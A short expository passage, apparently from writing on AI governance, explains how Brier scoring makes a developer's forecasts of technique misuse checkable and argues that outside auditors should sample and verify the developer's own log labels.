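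Probabilities are somewhat harder to manipulate, because they can be checked against later events. Under the Brier score, a developer that gives a technique a 1% probability of misuse gets a penalty of 0.98 if people misuse it, compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 30%. Over many forecasts, the developer gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, provided it can't also choose the outcomes. A developer that labels its own logs can make a low forecast look accurate by overlooking misuse, so outside auditors would have to draw the sample of conversations and check the labels.
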